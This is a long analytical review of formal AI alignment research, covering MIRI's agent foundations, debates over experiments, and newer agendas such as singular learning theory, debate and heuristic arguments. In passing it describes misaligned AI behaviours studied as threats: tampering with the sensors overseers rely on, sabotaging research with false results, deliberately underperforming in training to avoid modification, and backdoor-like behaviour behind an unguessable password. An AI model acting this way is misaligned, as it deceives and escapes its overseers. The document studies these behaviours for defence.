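### Drift, difficulty or the wrong kind of agent

There are three common explanations for why the programme contributed so little to AI safety. The work may have drifted from its problem, the problem may have been too hard, or deep learning may have produced systems to which MIRI's idea of an agent does not apply.

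Drift is the weakest explanation. Some of the papers do look like drift, since they barely mention their motivation, and Adam Shimi's complaint about nerd-sniped newcomers suggests that the formalism attracted people for its own sake. But MIRI chose from the beginning to work far from practice. Soares told the reviewers that MIRI mostly did not work backwards from imagined disasters. MIRI changed direction again in 2020 and 2024, which adds to the evidence from 2017 that its leaders were willing to give up their puzzles.

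The difficulty of alignment fits MIRI's record better. MIRI missed its 2020 benchmark, and its leaders eventually said that progress was too slow. However, the research they abandoned in 2020 was mainly the newer, software-based kind. Its failure suggests that alignment was hard for MIRI by any method, but it is little evidence about agent foundations in particular.

MIRI may also have made the problem harder than it needed to be. A researcher it used to fund blames it for neglecting learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, and for preferring tools it had invented itself. A reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" similarly complained in 2016 that an existing framework would have been sufficient. Soares defended the differences from that framework but admitted that the notation was needlessly unusual, since "we aren't natives to this subfield". The group had seven researchers, so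 it is hard to tell whether the problem was too hard or whether a larger or better-connected group could have solved it.

A problem that MIRI did solve can help separate difficulty from inapplicability. If difficulty had been the only obstacle, logical induction should by now have begun to help somebody make an AI system safer. Ngo counts several results in agent foundations as deep, but concedes that nobody has yet built on them in ways that make the depth obvious. An early contributor to the field sees little connection with the AI systems now in development. This evidence is moderate, because a theory can be useless until its other parts exist, just as calculus without a law of gravity would not have been enough to plan a trip to the Moon.

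MIRI's own hopes and its critics' forecast provide stronger evidence that the theory was inapplicable. MIRI hoped that basic research could change what people built. Instead, companies scaled up neural networks, and Ngo agrees that they came much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. The theory could have had influence by describing the systems that companies built or by leading them to build others, but it did neither. Open Philanthropy's advisers had forecast in 2016 that the work would be of little use if deep learning produced general AI first. Their forecast deserves more weight than later explanations because they made it before the outcome was known.

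The forecast could be wrong. Future systems might reason about themselves more like MIRI's ideal agents than present systems do, which is what Soares expected. Someone could show that the forecast is wrong sooner by using agent foundations to make a prediction about trained systems that passes the second test of progress. If researchers tried many such predictions and all failed, the most likely explanation, even for people who share MIRI's view of the danger, would be that agent foundations does not apply to trained systems.

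## Contact with experiments and relevance to safety

Researchers could test whether agent foundations applies to trained systems by using it to predict how those systems behave. Few try, and Altair (2025) explained why in *Agent foundations*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The argument that followed was about whether formal alignment work needs experiments to tie it to its motivating problem.

### Altair's case for the armchair

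Altair thinks his research is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians can choose their axioms freely, while scientists have to match their theories to observations. He wants to understand agents, which are real, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical, and he is still working out which mathematical objects to use. When people ask what experiments he plans, he feels as if they had asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

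He gives several reasons. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and building them just to study them would be too dangerous. He thinks existing models do not show the phenomenon he cares about. He also thinks AI differs from chemistry, where everyday experience fits many possible laws and only experiments can show which is right. In his view, researchers already know the laws underlying AI systems, such as the mathematics of computation, but do not yet understand what follows from them.

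Altair's model is the theory of computation. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove important things about it without checking each one against a machine. He thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory without knowing about transistors, if they had needed it to save the world.

He also cites nuclear physicists, who got the first chain reactions mostly right on the first try, but this example counts against his argument. Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in 1942, they built many smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction, and measured how neutrons multiplied in them. They avoided a dangerous experiment by doing safe ones on weaker versions of the reactor.

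### People and current models as test cases

The longest reply was a comment that LessWrong now shows as anonymous. The commenter mentions having once asked the forum "What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?", a question that the index page *Coherence Arguments* lists under the pseudonym sunwillrise.

Sunwillrise argued that Altair can already study people, who are generally intelligent and pursue goals some of the time, and current AI models, which are easy to experiment on. If a theory of agency can't be applied to either, there is little reason to trust it about future systems. A theorist could answer that the theory applies only to much more capable agents, but the first powerful AI systems matter most for safety. Sunwillrise quotes Soares's own expectation that these systems will be a tangle of makeshift parts without a clearly separate goal, so a theory that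 covers only more orderly agents might not apply to them.

The question about coherence arguments shows what kind of data might be missing. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap. After three swaps, this person has the fruit they started with and three cents less, and a trader can repeat the cycle. Theorems based on examples like this show that an agent whose preferences avoid such losses acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. People have used them to argue that advanced AI will single-mindedly pursue goals.

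In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour can fit this description. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. The theorems are true, but they cannot be used to distinguish the twitching robot from a dangerous one. Finding out which real systems behave like goal-directed agents, and in which respects, requires studying those systems. Sunwillrise is right that Altair needs this information, which cannot be worked out from the theorems alone.

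### Thought experiments and computability

The commenter aysja replied that many basic scientific concepts came from reasoning rather than experiment. One example was Rolf Landauer's 1961 argument that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Another was Erwin Schrödinger's proposal that genes are "aperiodic crystals", orderly structures that do not repeat and can therefore carry varied instructions.

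Sunwillrise answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists went on to test them, correct them and discard the bad ones. The two examples support this. Physicists could confirm Landauer's limit in 2012 because he had given them a number to measure. Schrödinger had started from experiments in which X-rays caused mutations, and X-ray images of DNA later helped to show that he was broadly right. In both cases the theory came before the decisive experiment, which is a fair defence of theorists who have no experiment to run yet, but not of a theory that never implies anything measurable.

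The theory of computation is a better example for Altair, though his history was shaky. He had written that Alan Turing developed it to build better computers, which two commenters, gjm and dsj, doubted. Dsj recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to answer a question of Hilbert's in pure mathematics, whether a mechanical procedure could decide every statement of logic. Altair admitted he wasn't very confident. In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations, and Turing's machine was a simplified model of such a person working on squared paper.

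Turing's definition of computability passed a test that required no experiments. Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel had arrived at definitions that looked quite different, but all three turned out to cover exactly the same functions. When independent attempts to define a vague idea agree like this, their shared result probably does not depend on anyone's taste. Agent foundations could pass a similar test, but its researchers have not yet agreed on a definition of an agent.

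Whether they ever will depends on what agency is like. Mateusz Bagiński, who sympathized with Altair, suggested that agents might resemble either computation or the complex systems that people have to observe and simulate before they can explain them. He mentioned Kleiber's law, that an animal's energy use grows as the ¾ power of its mass. Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived the law from the structure of the networks that carry resources around the body, but only after biologists had measured it. Bagiński left the question open, and the debate did not settle it.

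Altair clarified that he had meant to rule out experiments for now, not all contact with reality. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, that his whole purpose is to reduce the danger from AI, and that he hopes for a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years, he did not yet have a theory to test. His clarified position is much closer to sunwillrise's than the original post was. His hope for such predictions also conflicts with the post's claim that existing models do not show the phenomenon, because a theory that makes predictions about them must apply to them.

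One participant, Cole Wyeth, did offer a tested prediction, which was that language models would do reasonably well on sequences drawn from Solomonoff's universal distribution without any extra training for the task. This distribution favours sequences that short programs can produce, and a program's weight halves with each additional bit of length. Wyeth reported that the models apparently did do well. However, a system trained to predict enormous amounts of varied text should learn to look for simple patterns anyway, so people who had never heard of Solomonoff might well have predicted the same. Wyeth called the connection very loose and was working on a better example. His result is a small step towards the second test of progress, and more like it would be a better answer to sunwillrise than further argument.

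### Looking where the light is

Experiments tie a theory to the systems being tested, but those systems may have little to do with safety. The theorist John Wentworth made this complaint about most of the field in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (December 2024). He compared alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

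Wentworth imagined two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He produces some toy results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding. If many newcomers follow these two paths, the field fills up with people doing what is easy.

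The effect can be large even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between a hard problem and an easy one, and that each year 80 percent of those on the hard problem and 20 percent of those on the easy one give up. After two years, 2 people are working on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one. These figures are invented, but they show how a field can come to look unanimous without anyone changing their mind about what matters.

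He also described a third newcomer, Carol, who notices that a capable AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Training on sensor readings would then reward a system that fools the sensors as much as one that keeps people safe. Carol briefly wonders how to manage without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to an easier problem. She then justifies the switch, perhaps by deciding that the easier version is useful progress. Wentworth thought people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist were more likely to see a way to begin, and he wanted them to form a largely separate community.

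Wentworth assumes that most of the field is on the wrong track and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He concedes that his model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. A later reviewer of the post thought much of what he called streetlighting was sensible prioritization, since effort on a problem nobody can solve is wasted. Wentworth's model also applies to theorists, because a theorem about one's own definitions is as tangible a result as a toy experiment. sunwillrise had been half-tempted to call the theoretical side of the field "streetlighting".

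Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organize a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, but he was uncomfortable with Wentworth's support. Although he considers mathematical research on alignment neglected and possibly crucial, he thought it silly to dismiss everything else. He defended work on debate, experiments that break down the internal activity of neural networks, and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, which may influence policy more than any conceptual essay. He added that if theory succeeds, it will do so by engaging with mundane practical work.

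Another participant answered that the kind of data matters. Someone who wants to understand an operating system should read its code rather than watch the electrical charges in the computer's memory, even if the charges contain all the information. Similarly, measuring the parts of a neural network may not reveal its goals. This is a good reason to choose experiments carefully but a weak reason to do none, because researchers often find the useful level of description by trying several.

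### Experiments that advanced capabilities

In another 2026 essay, *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo argues that experimental alignment work has done worse than waste effort, because work justified as safety research helped companies build more powerful AI. He calls this approach "pragmatic alignment". Its supporters justified projects by their expected effect on safety, and almost never objected publicly when others misused such arguments.

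Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Researchers at OpenAI justified this as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people cannot check directly. In practice, the method made models much more useful. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of its InstructGPT model, trained this way, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT used InstructGPT's methods, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo says that the next step towards supervising more capable systems mostly never came.

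WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, had a weaker justification. Ngo remembers its developers arguing that models able to look things up would be more honest. But a system with access to the facts may still not report them truthfully. A colleague later recalled telling the people involved that the argument was obviously bad. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the feedback method, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo replies that the GPT-3 model in the InstructGPT comparison had been trained on examples, and people still preferred the much smaller InstructGPT model. This evidence is not conclusive, because InstructGPT's training may have fitted it to the tastes of the people judging it. Ngo is not confident that faster progress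 has been bad for the world. He also includes himself among those whose reasoning was distorted by prestige.

His case about relevance holds despite these doubts. The experiments measured well whether people liked a model's answers, but they could not show whether the method would still work once a system could mislead the people judging it, which was the question that had justified the research. Some supporters had also argued that rapid progress now would prevent a more sudden jump later. Ngo points out that people used this argument to defend speeding up one input to AI after another. Because the argument can justify almost any project, it does not show that a particular project is relevant to safety.

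### What each tie protects against

Contact with data and relevance to safety are therefore separate properties, and alignment research can have either without the other.

| | Relevant to the safety question | Relevance weak or not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| **In contact with data** | experiments on whether language models know when their answers are right | WebGPT |
| **Not in contact with data** | the sensor-tampering problem | cooperation between programs that search for proofs about each other |

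The experiments in the first cell come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), which Ngo singles out as an interesting scientific finding. The paper found that large models could often estimate how likely their own answers were to be right, but that a model trained to predict which questions it could answer became less reliable on new kinds of task. Both results bear on whether people can rely on an AI's own report when nobody can check the answer.

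The sensor-tampering problem is worth knowing about even without data, because it follows from what the training rewards. Cooperation between proof-searching programs is in the last cell because an early contributor sees little connection between it and the AI systems now in development. That could change if AI agents start to make agreements by reading each other's code.

A good experiment can reveal that a theory misdescribes trained systems, which a correct proof cannot do. But an experiment can also measure the wrong thing accurately, so researchers need an explicit argument that their question is relevant to safety. Altair's research has a clear purpose but still needs to be tested against data, while WebGPT had plenty of data but needed an argument for relevance. Neither safeguard prevents harmful side effects. Human feedback makes present systems follow instructions better, but it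 also sped up the development of the more capable systems that worried its inventors.

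## Formal alignment agendas since 2025

Formal alignment research has much more money than when Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI, and some of its theories now make predictions that researchers can test on trained networks. The largest new effort is Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 under the name Sequent by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Timaeus, a small research organization. Before anyone builds a superintelligent system, Resolution's founders want principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can test. They describe their research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail".

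Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is funding Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is more than forty times what the funder awarded MIRI in 2017, and the decision took six weeks. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Far more people work on the mainstream approach of adjusting a model's behaviour through further training. Arb Research estimated the number at more than 500 in its 2025 review of technical AI safety, though it spent only about two hours on each topic.

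The founders concede that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies train their largest models. The theory's progress towards doing so can be judged from four agendas, by what they have achieved as mathematics, as a theory of real systems, and on the safety question.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe over more than two decades, describes how models with redundant parameters learn. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) connects it to AI safety. Developers mostly align a system by choosing its training data, but two networks can do equally well on the same data while computing their answers in different ways, and then behave differently in new situations. The safety question is which of these networks training will produce. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* gives a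 similar reason for funding such work, noting that a model can do well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere.

The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the volume of parameter settings whose loss (a measure of how badly the network predicts) is within ε of the minimum there shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches 0. With one parameter u and a loss of u², these settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of u⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. With two parameters and a loss of (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the two parameters count as one and λ is again 1/2. A low coefficient means that many settings near the solution give nearly the same loss.

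Watanabe's main result concerns a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings and updates on the data. After n examples, the learner favours the solution for which

n × loss + λ log n

is smallest, ignoring smaller terms. Suppose a shortcut has a loss 0.001 higher than the intended solution but a coefficient lower by 10. After 10,000 examples, the shortcut's extra loss counts 10 against it and its lower coefficient counts 92 in its favour, so the learner prefers the shortcut. After a million examples the figures are 1,000 and 138, and it prefers the intended solution. The preference changes at about 117,000 examples. If the two solutions fit the training data equally well, more data of the same kind never changes the preference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw the worrying conclusion that a learner can settle on a simple, misaligned solution even when the data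 specify the right one.

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, rather than by Bayesian updating. People who apply the theory to networks assume that the two processes favour similar solutions. There is some evidence for this, but no general proof.

### Skalse's criticism and Murfet's reply

The best-known criticism is Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Many people hoped the theory would explain why neural networks usually do well on examples they have not seen, even when they have enough parameters to fit the training data in ways that would generalize badly. Skalse argued that the theory cannot explain this, because it does little to identify which functions a particular kind of network represents with many parameter settings and which with few. A low learning coefficient means that many parameter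 settings in a given model represent the solution, but the function itself may not be simple.

His example was a learner that fits polynomials, with some coefficients written as products of several parameters. He claimed that it would prefer x⁴ to a constant. The first person to reply doubted this, and a calculation supports them. With varied inputs, each of the polynomial's five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ is 5/2 for both functions, and the smaller terms favour the constant.

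A simpler example shows that Skalse's general point is still right. Suppose a learner has one parameter c and represents the functions (1 + c³)x². It gives x² when c is 0 and the zero function when c is −1. The coefficient of x² is within 0.001 of 1 when c is between −0.1 and 0.1, but it is within 0.001 of 0 only when c is in an interval about 300 times narrower. The local learning coefficient is 1/6 at x² and 1/2 at the zero function, so this learner starts out strongly biased towards x², the more complicated function. The general theory does not show that neural networks are different.

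Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who left a tenured post to apply the theory to alignment, replied that it comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalize, but does not explain why neural networks, among all such models, do so on the data people care about. Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism and that he "could not have described it better". Murfet also accepted that some introductions to the theory had misled readers, and said he saw its value in explaining how structure emerges during training. Skalse thought it could probably help with that.

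The exchange narrowed the theory's claims without refuting any theorem. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré usefully suggested that such criticism begin by setting out what people want from the theory alongside what it currently says.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that Watanabe's formula becomes exact with enough data, but warns that its error could be enormous for networks with very many parameters at realistic amounts of data. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) points out that experiments link the local coefficient to generalization, but that there is no theoretical guarantee yet. Mathematicians are still extending the theory, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves bounds for one small class of networks. Anyone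 who wants to use the theory on language models therefore has to rely on experiments.

### Testing the theory on trained networks

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the theory to choose training data that would steer a network towards one solution. They tested this on a small network learning to recognize correctly nested brackets. The training data excluded every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". Two rules then fit the data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only counts the brackets. Testing a network on the excluded strings shows which rule it has learned, because the nesting rule rejects them and the counting rule accepts them.

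Wang and Murfet estimated how much giving each training example more weight would raise each rule's coefficient. They then added strings of the kinds that seemed to separate the rules and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the strings left out |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With strings meant to make nesting costlier | 0.4% |
| With strings meant to make counting costlier | 49.7% |

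Both changes moved the networks in the intended direction, although the two rules classify every added string identically. Only the change against nesting worked for the predicted reason, by raising the coefficient of the nesting rule and leaving the other almost unchanged. The strings meant to discourage counting lowered the coefficients of both rules, and lowered that of nesting more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for their approximation, which assumes small changes.

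The confirmed predictions might also be less novel than they look. The strings that made nesting less favorable ended with extra closing brackets, so a network could reject them by counting, and an engineer who didn't know the theory might have guessed that they would encourage counting. But the theory made it possible to find the strings by calculation, which could matter when nobody has a good guess.

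Wang and Murfet also reweighted the training data of a language model with 3 million parameters. Giving no weight to the words that complete a repeated phrase almost entirely prevented the model from developing its mechanism for copying repeated phrases, and giving them four times the usual weight made the mechanism develop sooner. This is weaker evidence for the theory, since most people would expect a model to learn less about a pattern that has no weight in training.

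Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran a harder test on the language model Pythia-1B. They found which of the model's 144 components it uses to close brackets by removing components, then measured the geometry around each component's parameters at 154 points during training. If singular learning theory describes the network usefully, the components that matter more to the model's answers should also be more tightly constrained.

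Across training, changes in a component's curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises around its parameters, typically correlated at 0.51 with changes in its importance. But Ji and colleagues got almost the same correlation, 0.50, when they compared each component's curvature with the typical importance of all components, so most of the agreement reflected a trend shared by the whole model. At the end of training, the local learning coefficient ranked components by importance with a correlation of 0.64 on the artificial bracket task, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

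Ji and colleagues also asked what the theory adds to curvature, which statisticians had long measured in other ways. In the region where the model's predictions stay the same, the correction beyond curvature was 0.032 percent of the estimate at one typical setting. The usual method of estimating the coefficient moves each weight by several times its normal size, which takes the model far from the one under study. Estimates for large models made this way therefore need rechecking. The study covers one model and one artificial task, and its results support the geometric approach more than the parts of the theory that go beyond curvature.

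The most practical attempt so far is *Patterning in Practice*, which applies the same steering method (2026) to reward models with 9 billion parameters. Reward models learn people's preferences from human feedback, so a bias in one can spread to the systems it trains. Removing such a bias would be useful, and it would be progress on the safety question if developers adopted the method and their systems became safer.

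### Debate

The theory of AI debate starts from a different problem, which is how people can supervise systems whose work is too difficult for them to check. Geoffrey Irving, now head of research at Resolution, proposed debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. The theory models debate as a game between two powerful AI players and a human judge who can do only limited checking.

Suppose the players disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks each of them for the state of the calculation halfway through. If their answers differ, somebody made an error in the first half, and if they match, the disagreement comes from the second half. The judge repeats this on that half, and after 20 rounds the players disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and his colleagues showed that, if both players play perfectly, a judge can settle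 far more kinds of question this way than by checking one system's answer, as far as anyone knows.

Most real arguments are harder to divide into parts than calculations are. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the main difficulty, which is that a dishonest player can break a false claim into many plausible parts, with a flaw somewhere that nobody, not even that player, can find. The honest player may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which part is at fault. To deal with this, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new version of the game in 2025, in which one player breaks the claim into parts and the other only has to say how probable each part is. They proved that an honest player can then win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in those probabilities. It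 is not known whether people's questions usually meet this condition.

Experiments have tested the general idea of debate more than they have tested the theorems. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories the judges could not read, while two language models that had read the story argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with a debate and 60 percent without one. For judges that were weaker language models, the figures were 76 and 48 percent respectively. These improvements are large, but the questions were hard only because the judges could not see the text, which is different from having all the facts and being unable to follow the reasoning.

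Debate has the clearest tie to its motivating problem of the four agendas. In May 2025 Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Their example was an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Their argument rests on four claims:

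1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The company uses it in a way that tolerates some errors.

Each of the four claims in the safety case has gaps, which AISI turned into research problems for mathematicians and computer scientists. The theorems about debate mostly support the claim that good play implies honesty. The other three claims depend on training, monitoring and how the company uses the system, so even a perfect theorem about debate would leave most of the safety case unfinished. Outsiders can see from the list of problems what a new result would and would not contribute, which was much harder with MIRI's agenda.

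The strongest objection is to the claim that the system has become good at the game. A theorem about perfect players does not apply to a network that has not learned to play well, or that deliberately plays badly during training to avoid being changed. Resolution accepts this, and says that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the game's safe outcomes. It proposes combining two agendas, with learning theory identifying which outcomes training can reach and debate supplying the feedback that steers training towards them. The plan is sensible, but it needs partial success in both agendas, and the experiments on singular learning theory have so far steered only small models.

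Resolution also hopes to prove that an AI becomes safe as the amount of training grows. It says it aims to prove this only under assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves. Guarantees of this kind made logical induction impossible to test on a real system. The founders seem aware of this danger, since they want to use experiments to bring actual training as close as possible to the assumptions.

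### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, studies what people can conclude about a system's behaviour without proving or observing it. The safety question is whether a system that passes every test might still do something catastrophic in a rare situation. A system that fails once in a billion uses has a 99.9 percent chance of passing a million random tests.

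The formal object is a heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity by assuming that things are independent until someone points out a connection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) set out the idea. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, so if whether x is prime and whether x + 2 is prime were independent, the chance that both are prime would be 1/(ln x)². But if x is odd, so is x + 2, which makes the chance higher. Correcting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on raises the estimate by about 32 percent, and the result agrees closely with actual counts, although it is not a proof. ARC wants a general method for doing this with neural networks, starting from a crude estimate of how often a network misbehaves and improving it with each fact about how the network works.

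Such a method could succeed only if surprising behaviour always has an explanation. In 2025 ARC stated one version of this as a precise conjecture about circuits that scramble strings of 3n bits. Of the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, a random circuit should send about one in 2ⁿ to an output that also ends in n zeros. When n is 10, that is about 1,000 inputs. A circuit that sends none of them to such an output would be an incredible coincidence unless its structure ruled it out. ARC conjectured that every circuit of this kind has a short explanation that a fast program can check, while for 99 percent of random circuits no supposed explanation passes the check.

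The conjecture is good deconfusion because it replaces a vague hope with a statement that somebody could prove or refute. But even if it is true, an explanation of a network with billions of parameters may be too hard to find.

In an early test in 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small language models would produce particular rare outputs, without waiting for those outputs to appear. Searching for inputs that cause the output gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than ordinary random testing. Extrapolation was closer to ARC's programme, so the result counts slightly against the programme, though the method was simple and better ones may exist. Searching also cannot find a behaviour that appears only after a password nobody can guess, a limit ARC wants to avoid.

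Resolution lists heuristic arguments among the areas it wants to support. It expects that some deep ideas from such long-term agendas can be used sooner on top of current methods. Once someone does this, it would be a fair answer to people who think the agenda is too ambitious.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, who complained that the field was searching where it was easiest to look, has his own formal agenda. It is based on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many different minds will arrive at the same concepts because the world makes some summaries much more useful than others. A standard example is the temperature of a gas, which captures almost everything that one part of a container reveals about a distant part. If an AI system's internal concepts correspond to human ones, people can hope to find the concept they mean inside the system and refer to it.

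In 2023 Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner argued that John Wentworth's theorems did not establish the main claims of his natural abstraction hypothesis, that some definitions were missing or too narrow, and that there was little experimental evidence. Wentworth and David Lorell answered part of the critique in a 2025 paper, "Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies", which proves conditions under which one observer can translate another's concepts.

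The exact version has a short proof. Let X and Y be observations of two parts of the world, and suppose that two observers, Anna and Ben, agree on how likely each combination of them is. Anna has a summary A such that, once A is known, X gives no further information about Y. Ben has a summary B that anyone can work out from X alone, and also from Y alone. Since X and Y are independent once A is known, B must then be independent of itself, which is possible only if A determines B. If both summaries have both properties, each observer can work out the other's summary from their own.

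Wentworth and Lorell proved that the result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately, which matters because real summaries are never exact. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation. These proofs are real mathematical progress and answer the objection that the central theorem was missing. They do not show that concepts such as harm or consent satisfy the conditions, or that neural networks learn summaries that do. Researchers could test the claim about networks by looking for such a summary in each of two differently trained networks and checking whether the predicted translation works.

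### Missing results and failed predictions

*Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces that the team will study concepts, trust and game theory, partly continuing the work in *Understanding Trust*. The announcement's author thinks this work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and considers efforts to delay superintelligence more important. The team joined Resolution partly to use AI to speed up its research.

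Resolution relies heavily on such automation. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research is on the right track. That is doubtful when AI systems can prove theorems about almost any definition. But the founders also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that their own proofs will concern simplified models and will always benefit from experimental checks. Their portfolio is also less diversified than one would expect from the number of agendas, because most plans for combining agendas depend on the same two or three.

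Debate is eight years old, so its theory should by now be guiding experiments on questions that judges cannot answer even with all the facts in front of them. ARC's work on heuristic arguments is about four years old, so it is less of a problem that it has produced mostly definitions and conjectures. Watanabe's theory is much older, but people have applied it to alignment for only a few years. In that work, a prediction about a mechanism failed on the bracket task, and Ji and colleagues' low correlation on natural text suggests that the measurements may not extend beyond simple tasks. Both results are more informative than having no result, because researchers can try to explain them.

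In the table, "none yet" means that researchers in the area say the result is missing. "Not assessed" means that the comparison does not cover that point, which counts neither for nor against an agenda.

| Agenda | Progress as mathematics | Progress as a theory of real systems | Progress on the safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | strong for Bayesian learners; no guarantee for gradient descent | steered small networks, once by an unpredicted mechanism; weak match on natural text in a model with a billion parameters | none yet in the largest models |
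| Debate | proofs for ideal players under stated conditions | debate helped judges who could not see a text; the 2025 version of the game not assessed | supports one of four claims in an unfinished safety case |
| Heuristic arguments | a precise conjecture | a simple method beat random testing but lost to searching | none yet in the largest models |
| Natural abstractions | a translation theorem that also holds approximately | not assessed | not assessed |

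## Practices that tie formal work to its problem

A missing result or a failed prediction is informative only if researchers have said beforehand what their theory should deliver. Several practices require them to state this goal, or show them early that their work is moving away from it. The evidence for these practices is modest in every case because it comes mostly from researchers' accounts of their own projects.

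### Writing down the tie

The easiest practice is, before trying to prove a theorem, to write down how it relates to its motivating problem and what somebody would do differently if the proof succeeded.

In the successor problem, researchers might hope to prove that an agent meeting certain conditions will approve only successors that keep its goal, without examining each of the successors' future decisions. A company that lets an AI system help build the next one might then require the current system to meet those conditions, and otherwise have a person approve every change. The argument from the theorem to this policy has five steps.

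| Link | What has to be true | Observation that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety question | AI systems help to build their successors, and goals can go wrong in the process | audits of several generations trace every change of goal to faulty training data or human mistakes |
| Model | a system approves a successor only if it can justify trusting it | systems approve the same successors whether they receive a sound justification, a broken one or none |
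| Formal problem | the system has to trust its successor's future decisions in general | a small checker that examines one change at a time catches nearly all the harmful changes testers plant, at a bearable cost |
| Result | real systems come close enough to meeting the theorem's conditions | systems that nearly meet the conditions approve harmful successors as often as other systems do |
| Use | the company can tell whether a system meets the conditions, and will act on the answer | the company would make the same decision either way |

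Someone could now use existing language models to look for the second observation. That link was already weak in 2016 for agents that act only on proofs, when reviewers expected real agents to reason by heuristics. The table would have given researchers a reason to test the model before refining the theorem.

Writing down the tie between a paper and its problem also catches papers whose purpose readers have to guess. One reviewer of MIRI's paper on theorem-proving software had to guess its connection to safety, which one paragraph in the paper would have explained. Soares found the guess more or less right. He told another reviewer that building practical AI systems out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". He wanted to encourage researchers who verify software to make tools for AI systems that change themselves, and to check an idea about self-trust by implementing it. This tie differs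 from the one in the table, and it would fail if those researchers ignored the work. Before the review, Soares had doubted that reviewers would give good answers about the paper's bearing on AI, because he remembered the paper leaving out that motivation.

The practice takes an afternoon, but it can produce a persuasive story that nobody believes, like the claims of applicability that Papadimitriou admitted making. The last column of the table is the best protection against this, because it is hard to name an observation that would refute a claim with no content.

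### Looking for a story of failure

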